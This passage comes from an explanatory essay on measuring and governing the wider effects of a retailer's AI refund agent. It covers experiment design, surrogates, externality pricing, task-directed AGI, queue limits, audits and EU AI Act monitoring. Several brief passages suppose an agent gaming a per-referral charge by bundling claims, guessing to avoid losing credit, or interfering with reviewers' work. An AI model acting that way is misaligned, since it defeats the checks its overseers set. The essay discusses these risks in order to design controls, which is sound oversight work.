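Splitting budgets also preserves statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect. Liu and colleagues found that when an effect is large enough for a budget split to detect 80 per cent of the time, switchbacks would detect it only about 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than the rate of false alarms. *Scaling Reliable Experimentation in a Two-Sided AdTech Marketplace* (Restelli and Garcia Alvarado, 2026) describes a version of budget splitting at the online retailer Zalando that supports several experiments at once.

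The method assumes that a market with half the members and half the money behaves like the whole. That is reasonable with millions of members, but less so when a company runs many experiments and each gets a small share of the market. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of isolation at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by splitting viewers and video creators into separate markets and changing nothing else. Reducing the share of creators available to a fixed group of viewers from 70 to 10 per cent cut the time spent on unfamiliar content by 12.3 per cent. In a market with 2 per cent of both viewers and creators, that time fell by 29.8 per cent. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large or less.

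Part of the reason is that a smaller catalogue contains fewer excellent matches for each viewer. Shen and colleagues calculate the loss in the expected quality of the best match when a fraction *p* of *n* items remains. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, in which exceptional matches are very rare, the loss is approximately

ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)

Keeping a tenth of a million items costs 16 per cent, and keeping a tenth of a billion costs 11 per cent. If exceptional matches are more common, so that the chance of exceeding quality *x* falls roughly as 1/xᵅ, the loss approaches

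1 − p^(1/α)

With α = 10, keeping a tenth causes a 21 per cent loss however large the platform grows. This loss affects both groups in a trial, but the trial measures the change in a poorer market than the one where the company will launch it.

For refunds, the scarce resource is the reviewers' time. The manager can assign half the reviewers to the agent's cases and half to the clerks' cases, and divide new fraud reports between the halves at random. If each half behaves like the full team, the agent's customers wait 7 days and the clerks' customers wait 10, so the comparison gives the true gain of 3 days. The retailer can also compare the two fraud queues. The team's small size weakens this design, because with four reviewers each half has two, and one person's leave removes half its capacity.

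### When two systems learn from the same data

Groups in a trial can also affect each other through shared data. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, study trials of two recommendation algorithms that learn from a common pool of results. The first always recommends whatever has worked best so far, so on its own it may get stuck on a poor choice. The second sometimes tries alternatives, which reduces its immediate success. When they share data, the first algorithm learns from the alternatives the second tries, without the same loss of immediate success. It can therefore outperform the second in the trial even though it would do worse alone.

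This can reverse the direction of a result. Liu and colleagues had not seen competition for advertising budgets have that effect. Two versions of the refund agent could have the same problem if they shared notes on which questions helped to settle claims. Keeping separate notes would prevent it, but each version would learn more slowly.

Li and colleagues suggest a warning test for cases where separation is impractical. The company gradually gives more users the version that appears better. If overall performance gets worse as that version's share grows, the trial may have identified the wrong version as better.

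### Guardrails for the people a change might harm

Even an accurate estimate of the total effect can hide a loss to one group. For instance, if a ride-hailing company pays drivers extra to work in certain zones, total trips could rise while drivers leave neighbouring zones where passengers already wait longest. The company can use trips in those underserved zones as a guardrail metric.

Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, developed a method for choosing the zones. A plan passes only if

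estimated change in the guardrail − allowance for bias − allowance for chance ≥ −tolerance

The company needs the bias allowance because past data rarely include the exact pattern of treated neighbours that a plan would create, so it has to estimate from similar patterns. The allowance for chance covers all the plans together, because the plan that looks best is often one whose estimate is too favourable by chance. If no plan both passes and has an estimated gain, the company changes nothing.

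Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulation built from 3.1 million trips in New York City. When spillovers harmed only underserved zones, 0.06 per cent of the plans it chose broke the guardrail, compared with 16 per cent for a rule that relied on the estimated change alone. The method chose no plan about a quarter of the time, so the company would sometimes give up a real gain. Its protection can also fail if drivers come from beyond the neighbouring zones in the model.

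The refund manager could apply the same test to the time within which nine in ten fraud reports get a first look. Suppose the split-team trial estimates that the agent adds 0.3 days, and the manager will tolerate up to 0.5. If halving the team could have biased the estimate by 0.2 days and chance could account for another 0.4, the true increase could be as much as 0.9 days, so the agent doesn't pass even though the estimate is within the tolerance.

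### Effects that arrive late

A customer can dispute a card charge six weeks after the agent refuses a claim. A company can measure delayed effects like this directly with a long-term holdout, a random group that goes without the change for months while everyone else receives it.

Facebook once removed several measures of content quality from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month they were more active on most metrics, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on their workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The participants thought such reversals were rare. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Reversals were more likely for changes to content quality,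 for pricing and for games that pushed players hard to spend money.

The evidence comes mainly from experiments that companies chose to continue, and companies usually stop obvious failures early. It also concerns users of the product being tested. The effects of delaying fraud reports could develop differently.

A holdout doesn't remove interference. Suppose the retailer uses the agent for 99 per cent of customers and holds out the other 1 per cent. Congestion adds about 5 days for everyone, so the held-out customers wait about 15 days and the rest about 7. However long the holdout runs, it shows a gain of 8 days, when the true gain is 3.

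### Surrogates

Instead of waiting for a late outcome, a company can use a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one prediction. An analyst uses past data to learn how the early outcomes predict the late one, predicts the late outcome for everyone in a new trial, and compares the average predictions for the treated and control groups. For a job-training programme in California, the paper uses outcomes from the first six quarters to estimate effects over nine years.

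*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method:

- Random assignment: the new trial assigns its treatment by chance, at least among people with the same starting characteristics.
- Surrogacy: once an analyst knows someone's early outcomes and starting characteristics, knowing whether they received the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of the late outcome.
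- Comparability: early outcomes predict the late outcome in the same way in the past data and the new trial.

Surrogacy is a demanding assumption. In this invented example, the retailer uses complaints within a week of a refusal to predict card disputes:

| | Clerks' refusals | Agent's refusals, predicted | Agent's refusals, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who complain | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Dispute rate among those who complain | 30% | 30% | 30% |
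| Dispute rate among those who don't | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Overall dispute rate | 4.8% | 3.7% | 6.5% |

The agent's refusals attract fewer complaints, so the surrogate predicts fewer disputes. But disputes rise, because some customers have decided that complaining to a machine is pointless and gone straight to their card company. The prediction fails because the agent affects disputes in a way that doesn't depend on complaints.

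*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how surrogacy can also fail when something unmeasured influences both the early and the late outcome. For example, people with more free time may use a service more this week and also stay with it longer, even if the extra use doesn't cause them to stay. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the later outcome.

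### The heart-drug trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death, and some drugs suppress those beats. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the hypothesis of the trial (CAST) was that suppressing them would improve survival.

The trial enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved before the comparison began. The investigators then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The investigators stopped giving both drugs early.

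The extra heartbeats did signal danger, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't remove it. If the trial hadn't counted deaths, the drugs would have looked successful. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, warns against applying the result to kinds of heart disease outside the trial. CAST shows that a surrogate can predict an outcome well among untreated people and still fail as a measure of treatment, though it doesn't discredit every surrogate.

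### Learning from past experiments

A company can check a surrogate against its own finished experiments. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. One reason surrogacy can fail is that many treatments continue after the early measurements end and keep changing behaviour in ways those measurements can't capture.

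Their alternative is to find past experiments in which the treatment effect followed a similar course over the first 20 days, learn from them how early effects relate to the effect on day 55, and apply that relationship to the new experiment. This avoids having to predict each customer's later behaviour or assume surrogacy for individual customers, but the new experiment still has to resemble some of the old ones.

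Sigerson and colleagues found that many organisations have too few long experiments to learn from. The participants often did about as well with the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same metric, as with more complex ones. They also described how a surrogate can fail once people target it. For example, past experiments might show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If a team then notifies every user on day 7, it raises activity that day without raising it on day 60. The participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. The retailer has no past trials to draw on, so it will have to wait for the disputes.

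### What no design recovers

Every design described so far needs a comparison group that the change hasn't affected. If most retailers adopt refund agents, card companies may tighten their rules on disputes for everyone, including customers of retailers that still use clerks. Galdin and Silbert could compare Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT's release, but they couldn't observe the site over the same period without language models. Comparing countries or industries can help, but countries and industries also differ in other ways and affect one another.

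Rare events need enormous samples. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 normally leads to a serious loss, and the agent doubles that rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase with the usual 5 per cent threshold, a trial needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

requests in each group. At 400 requests a month, half in each group, that would take nearly a century. If no serious loss occurred in the first year, the manager would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent had doubled the risk.

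The system may also change before the measurement ends. The leading models that Epoch AI tested in October 2026 had successors a month later, so a retailer waiting six weeks for disputes could be measuring an agent it no longer uses. The retailer could freeze the agent to isolate one version's effect, but that version would be old. Updating the agent would combine the effects of several versions, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating those effects as an open problem. Customers and reviewers also change, partly in response to the agent.

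Finally, a trial can't settle which outcomes matter, so two managers could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the agent helped overall. Suppose the agent saves 400 customers 3 days each, or 1,200 days in total, and adds 675 days of waiting for people with fraud reports, as in the earlier congestion example. If every day counts equally, the agent saves a net 525 days. If a day's delay to a fraud report matters twice as much, it adds the equivalent of 150 days.

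### Simulation as a partial substitute

A simulation can show what happens with the agent everywhere and what happens without it, two situations that nobody can observe together in reality. It can also include rare events as often as necessary and run for a simulated year in minutes. But its results depend on the rules built into it. Liu and colleagues point out that a model able to capture a market accurately would make experiments unnecessary, and that nobody can test many of the assumptions such models require.

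Matching a trial's results isn't enough to validate a simulation. Suppose two analysts model the refund queue, and both models reproduce the 10-day wait before the trial and the waits of 4 and 12 days during it. Congestion grows in proportion to the agent's share of requests in one model and with the square of that share in the other.

| Agent's share of requests | Congestion in proportion to share | Congestion with the square of share |
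|---|---|---|
| Half: wait with the agent | 4 days | 4 days |
| Half: wait with a clerk | 12 days | 12 days |
| All: wait with the agent | 6 days | 10 days |

One model predicts a gain of 4 days and the other predicts no gain. The true wait in the example, 7 days, lies between the waits they predict. Neither analyst thought to include customers who learn to split large claims into smaller ones.

Simulations are more useful for planning an experiment. Holtz and colleagues suggest using them to compare designs under plausible assumptions about carryover and competition before a company runs one for months. Simulations can also show which measurement would settle a disagreement. If the agent handled three-quarters of requests, the clerks' customers would wait 13 days under the first analyst's model and 14.5 days under the second's. The manager can give the agent that share, let the queue settle,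 and measure the wait for a few weeks before giving the agent every request.

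## Deciding whether systemic effects belong in the agent's objective

The manager now has reason to think that the refund agent slows down other work, and must decide whether to mention this in its instructions. If the manager tells the agent to clear the refunds and keep the rest of the company running well, no record would ever show that the second part was finished, and the heads of fraud and sales could disagree about how well it was going. If the instructions cover only the refunds, the agent can pass its completion test while 450 other cases, most of them fraud reports, wait longer for a reviewer.

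The manager could penalize the harm in the agent's objective, let the people who run the queues deal with it, or set a limit at which the agent pauses.

### Charging for the harm

In economics, a negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the economist Arthur Pigou used factory smoke as an example. A tax that makes the polluter pay for the damage is now called Pigouvian.

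The refund agent's objective already accounts for a systemic effect in this way, because the £200 limit for requesting a second review allows for the delay to fraud work. The agent can follow that rule without any information about the fraud queue, and its task stays finite because it isn't rewarded for improving the queue.

The same method is harder to apply to referrals. In the earlier congestion example, the total delay grows with the square of the number of referrals, so the *k*th referral in a batch adds (2*k* − 1)/12 days of waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day costs £2. The agent has 90 doubtful claims, and referring the most doubtful one saves the retailer nearly £30 in likely mistakes. The saving falls by a third of a pound with each further claim, reaching zero at the ninetieth. If the agent refers every claim that is worth at least the price, the result depends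 on where the manager measures the delay:

| Where the manager measures the delay | Price per referral | Claims referred |
|---|---|---|
| One referral on its own | £0.17 | 89 |
| The 45th referral | About £15 | 45 |
| The 90th referral | About £30 | 0 |

The best price is £15, because the 45th referral is worth slightly more than the delay it causes and the 46th is worth slightly less. But the manager can't find that price by measuring the delay at the current 90 referrals. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of the shared risks that people create by relying on AI. In that model, the right tax is the sum of three costs that individual users ignore, including the increase in expected losses from a crisis. A regulator would have to calculate all three at the level of AI use that is best for society, which may be far from the present level.

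The manager also has to put a value on a day's delay. If a day costs £4 instead of £2, the right price is £20 and the agent should refer only 30 claims. At £15, the agent would still refer 45, and part of the harm would remain unpriced. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns of this problem for any tax that underestimates the damage.

Governments usually have to tax something they can count. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data centres' electricity use, carbon emissions, the number of computing operations and the tokens that companies sell to users. Each is a proxy for some wider harm, and people can exploit proxies. For example, an agent charged for each referral could reduce the charge by combining three doubtful claims into one referral.

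The manager could avoid choosing a proxy by making a healthy fraud queue one of the agent's goals. But an agent with that goal could always do a little more for the queue, and would have a reason to interfere with how the reviewers work. The agent would also need a standard for judging distant consequences. Großmann, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), argues that no stable standard exists, because people's values conflict and change over time, and a standard based on consequences leaves the time horizon unclear. His example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called this a success, but it would count as a failure if Transformers later contributed to severe harm.

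Großmann adds that AI systems can change the values people use to judge them. The retailer's staff, for example, might come to treat a four-day wait for fraud reports as normal when they set next year's target.

### Leaving wider effects to people

Yudkowsky's design for a task-directed AI deliberately leaves such judgements to people. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that carries out a series of limited orders from humans. The alternative is what Bostrom calls a Sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. In the discussion below the entry, a defender of the task-directed design writes that forecasting the distant future "is up to the humans". The AI succeeds if it carries out the order safely, and the people who gave the order are responsible for whether it was a good idea.

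*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI ordered to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI must not use poisonous paint or run over people near the cars, and it should ask before taking over new resources. Specifying this task is still demanding, but Arbital suggests that it may be much simpler than writing a complete account of what people value. The AI can also ask questions during the task, and its designers can limit its powers to what the task needs.

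People can also respond to wider effects in ways the agent can't. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a tax can help without pricing a harm, by paying for the staff who enforce the rules. The retailer could similarly hire another reviewer. If four reviewers together handle 30 cases a day, a fifth reviewer would raise capacity to 37.5, and the same 90 referrals would then add 216 days of waiting instead of 675.

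Arbital's main concern about the design is moral hazard, since control of a powerful and obedient system may tempt its users to misuse it. The refund manager faces a mild form of this temptation, because the company judges the manager on refunds while the delay appears in another department's figures.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects in the same discussion that the design needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. If people need AI systems to help them make those decisions, and those systems need human decisions too, the work could grow exponentially. He prefers an AI that predicts what a person would tell it to do and asks only occasionally. The reply is that an AI could learn to make a burrito with few side effects long before it could predict what people would think of the long-term effect on society of AIs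 making burritos.

Neither has tested this on the powerful systems they have in mind. For the retailer, the strength of Christiano's objection depends on how many agents it runs. One manager can review a week of one agent's work, but probably not a week of work by 50 agents that share reviewers and customers.

### When every agent does its own job

Großmann's strongest objection to relying on narrow tasks is that alignment doesn't compose. Even if every AI system does what its users intend, the systems can cause harm together or through people's reactions to them. Someone therefore has to check the systems as a group, separately from checking each one, and then check how the group affects the institutions around it.

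One of Großmann's examples is a study by Ensign and colleagues (2018) of software that decides where to send police. Police record more crime where they patrol, the software learns from those records, and it sends more police to the same places. This loop can run out of control even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police are sent. Großmann also describes an experiment with models trained to follow the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but the groups' solutions scored worse on ethics.

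Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments on groups first established that each agent was perfectly aligned. The experiments show that training individual models well doesn't guarantee good results from a group, which is weaker than his general claim. But the general claim holds without the experiments, as the earlier example shows. Three departments' agents each send 12 cases a day to reviewers who can handle 30 in total, so a backlog would build up even if every referral were correct.

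Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is to treat AI as a normal technology, whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. On this view, a retailer that notices the backlog can change its procedures, as it would with any new software. Großmann agrees that institutions matter but argues that they also adapt to AI in ways that create new risks. Some institutions are vulnerable because they rely on certain actions being slow or expensive. A public office that expects a few dozen comments on a proposal may be unable to cope once anyone can submit hundreds.

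The argument is a weaker objection to task-directed AI than the paper's title suggests. It refutes the idea that checking each agent is enough, but task-directed AI already leaves the wider effects to people. Großmann himself wants to keep technical alignment as a complement to political and institutional measures. The two positions differ mainly over how well people will manage the wider effects, which depends on whether they have the necessary information and the authority to act on it.

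### Limits that pause the agent

A limit on the shared queue would control all three departments' agents without giving any of them a new goal. In the refund case, nine in ten fraud reports normally get a first look within one working day, and the manager will tolerate an extra half day. The reviewers handle 30 cases a day, so the software can block new referrals whenever 45 cases are waiting. This turns a guardrail metric that people had only been watching into a constraint.

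On Monday, 25 other cases arrive, which leaves room for 20 referrals. The reviewers clear 30 of the 45 cases, so when another 25 arrive on Tuesday, the agent can refer five more. The same happens each day through Friday. The agent can therefore refer 40 of its 90 doubtful claims that week, and nobody waits much more than a day and a half.

The other 50 claims are still open on Friday. The limit has protected the fraud queue but left customers waiting for refunds they are owed, and someone has to decide whether to extend the deadline or bring in another reviewer. This is better than a hidden backlog because the people responsible can see the choice while they still have time to make it.

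A limit is also cruder than a price. The agent is not penalized for delay below the limit, and once the queue is full, even a very valuable referral has to wait. A cap-and-trade scheme addresses part of this problem by fixing the total and letting users trade their shares. The retailer could give each department a share of the places in the queue and let departments with less urgent cases sell theirs.

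The main objection is that a limit works only for harms that people have identified and can measure in time. If a card dispute arrives six weeks after a run, it is too late for the limit to pause that run. A badly designed limit can also encourage the agent to guess. If the agent loses credit for every claim it leaves open, it has a reason to guess when it can't refer a claim.

### What outside reviewers would examine

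To find harms that the agent's objective doesn't penalize or limit, someone other than the agent's operator has to trace the agent's effects through other people's work. This requires records from several teams, accounts from the people affected, and a comparison with what happened before the agent was deployed.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) proposes auditing the whole chain of components and organisations behind an AI system. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan. The company ends up with a formal report of a serious case after an employee mentioned a moment of stress.

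An auditor who examined only the language model could find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to the information it received. An auditor who examined the finished chatbot might notice the overreaction without finding its cause. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace both component cascades, in which each part changes what the next part receives, and stakeholder cascades, in which different organisations control different parts, often without being able to see the others.

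Agents make this harder because they can choose their tools during a run, so the chain may differ between cases. For the refund agent, an auditor would need records from the model's supplier, the payment system and the review queue, and would have to count the reviewers' time as part of the chain, as well as the data the agent sent. Neumann and Singh set out directions for research but don't report such an audit.

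Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, start with the people affected and work back to the system. They presented the framework at a 2026 conference whose proceedings carry the later date. They sort effects by their distance from the system's output, as *Reality Check* does, so changes in daily work are secondary effects and later changes in productivity are tertiary. The framework has six stages, which they illustrate with a school chatbot:

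1. Contextualize: teachers and school leaders say what worries them, such as teachers relying too heavily on the chatbot.
2. Identify: evaluators turn that worry into something observable, such as how often teachers check quizzes the chatbot has written.
3. Represent: teachers with varied experience try the chatbot on realistic tasks, and the trial includes people who don't normally use AI.
4. Compare: evaluators compare this behaviour with the results of automated tests on the same scenarios.
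5. Learn: the school discusses the findings and decides what to change.
6. Extend: the school keeps monitoring, and returns to the first stage if the situation changes.

For refunds, the first stage would bring in the fraud team. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams may be unable to carry it out alone. The classroom example is an illustration rather than a field trial, so it provides no evidence that the six stages find more harms than a simpler review.

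FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, is meant to share that cost. Virginia State University's *FRAME* page describes it as a global initiative to give decision-makers outside AI development better evidence about the systems they deploy. Under the plan in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), thousands of remote participants would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report when they corrected, worked around or abandoned them. Automated runs would attempt the same tasks, and a "metrics hub" would turn the differences into measures organisations could compare, such as how much rework a tool creates.

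Schwartz and Waters say this infrastructure is still being developed. It should be good at revealing work that a benchmark misses, such as the time people spend checking an AI's answers. It would probably be less useful for the refund queue's main problem, because participants working on separate tasks don't compete for the same four reviewers.

These proposals combine methods that organisations already use. Online platforms run long-term experiments, and Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace field study in which generative AI gave employees more tasks to juggle and didn't free up their time. NIST has published a framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing AI's real-world impact. No one has yet tested whether joining the methods into one process, as CIRCLE and FRAME propose, works better than using them separately.

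### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 will require them to report serious incidents.

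The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, amended these rules. Providers still need a written monitoring plan, but the European Commission can no longer impose a standard template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The amendment also changes the dates. It postpones the rules that define high-risk systems, along with the main requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to them. For AI in many regulated products, this is earlier than before. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applicable from that date.

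The monitoring duty probably has little practical effect yet. It covers high-risk systems, but neither the rules that define these systems nor the requirements that providers are supposed to check apply yet. Operators of high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start will generally be exempt unless the design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

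Even when the duty applies fully, it won't require the kind of study the refund manager needs. Article 72 concerns a system's performance and its compliance with the Act. It doesn't require a comparison group or a measurement of delays to people who never dealt with the system. The duty also falls on the provider, not on a retailer that only uses the agent, and refund decisions aren't among the Act's listed high-risk uses. The retailer will therefore review these effects only if it chooses to.

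### Where each effect goes in the refund case

The manager puts an effect into the objective if a program can apply a rule for it to a single order before the agent acts. If the effect's harm appears during the run and people can agree how much is too much, the manager sets a constraint. The manager leaves all other effects to a review with a fixed date.

| Effect | Where it goes | What happens |
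|---|---|---|
| Each second review takes a little time from fraud work | Objective | The £200 limit already includes 60p for the delay |
| Customers split large claims to stay under £200 | Objective | The agent adds up all claims on one order before it applies the limit |
| Referrals accumulate and fraud reports wait | Constraint | The software blocks referrals while 45 cases are waiting |
| Reviewers drift towards the agent's recommendations | Review every three months | The team compares decisions made with and without the recommendation before using them to test a new version |
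| The agent misreads one rule every month | Review eight weeks after each run | The manager counts the disputes customers have won under each rule |
| A late fraud report leads to a loss discovered the next month | Review eight weeks after each run | The fraud team checks its losses against the delayed reports |

Only a few lines of this reach the agent:

> Add together all claims on the same order before you apply the £200 limit. If the software blocks a referral because the review queue is full, leave the request open and mark it "out of budget", which is an acceptable result. Do not pay or refuse a doubtful claim just because you cannot refer it. You get no credit for the length of the review queue.

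The retailer also has to decide who can withdraw the agent. The operations manager gets credit for clearing refunds, so leaving the decision to them alone would be unwise. Either the operations manager or the head of fraud can therefore withdraw the agent alone, but both must agree before it returns. Each names a deputy, because the head of fraud was away when the first run ended.

Switching off the agent would still leave its referrals in the queue. Yudkowsky describes the same difficulty with an AI that is building tiny machines when someone presses its abort button, since the machines have to stop too. When someone withdraws the refund agent, a clerk removes any referrals that the reviewers haven't opened and takes over the unfinished requests. The agent's permission to run also expires if a review is overdue, so the software won't start the next month's list until the review has taken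 place.
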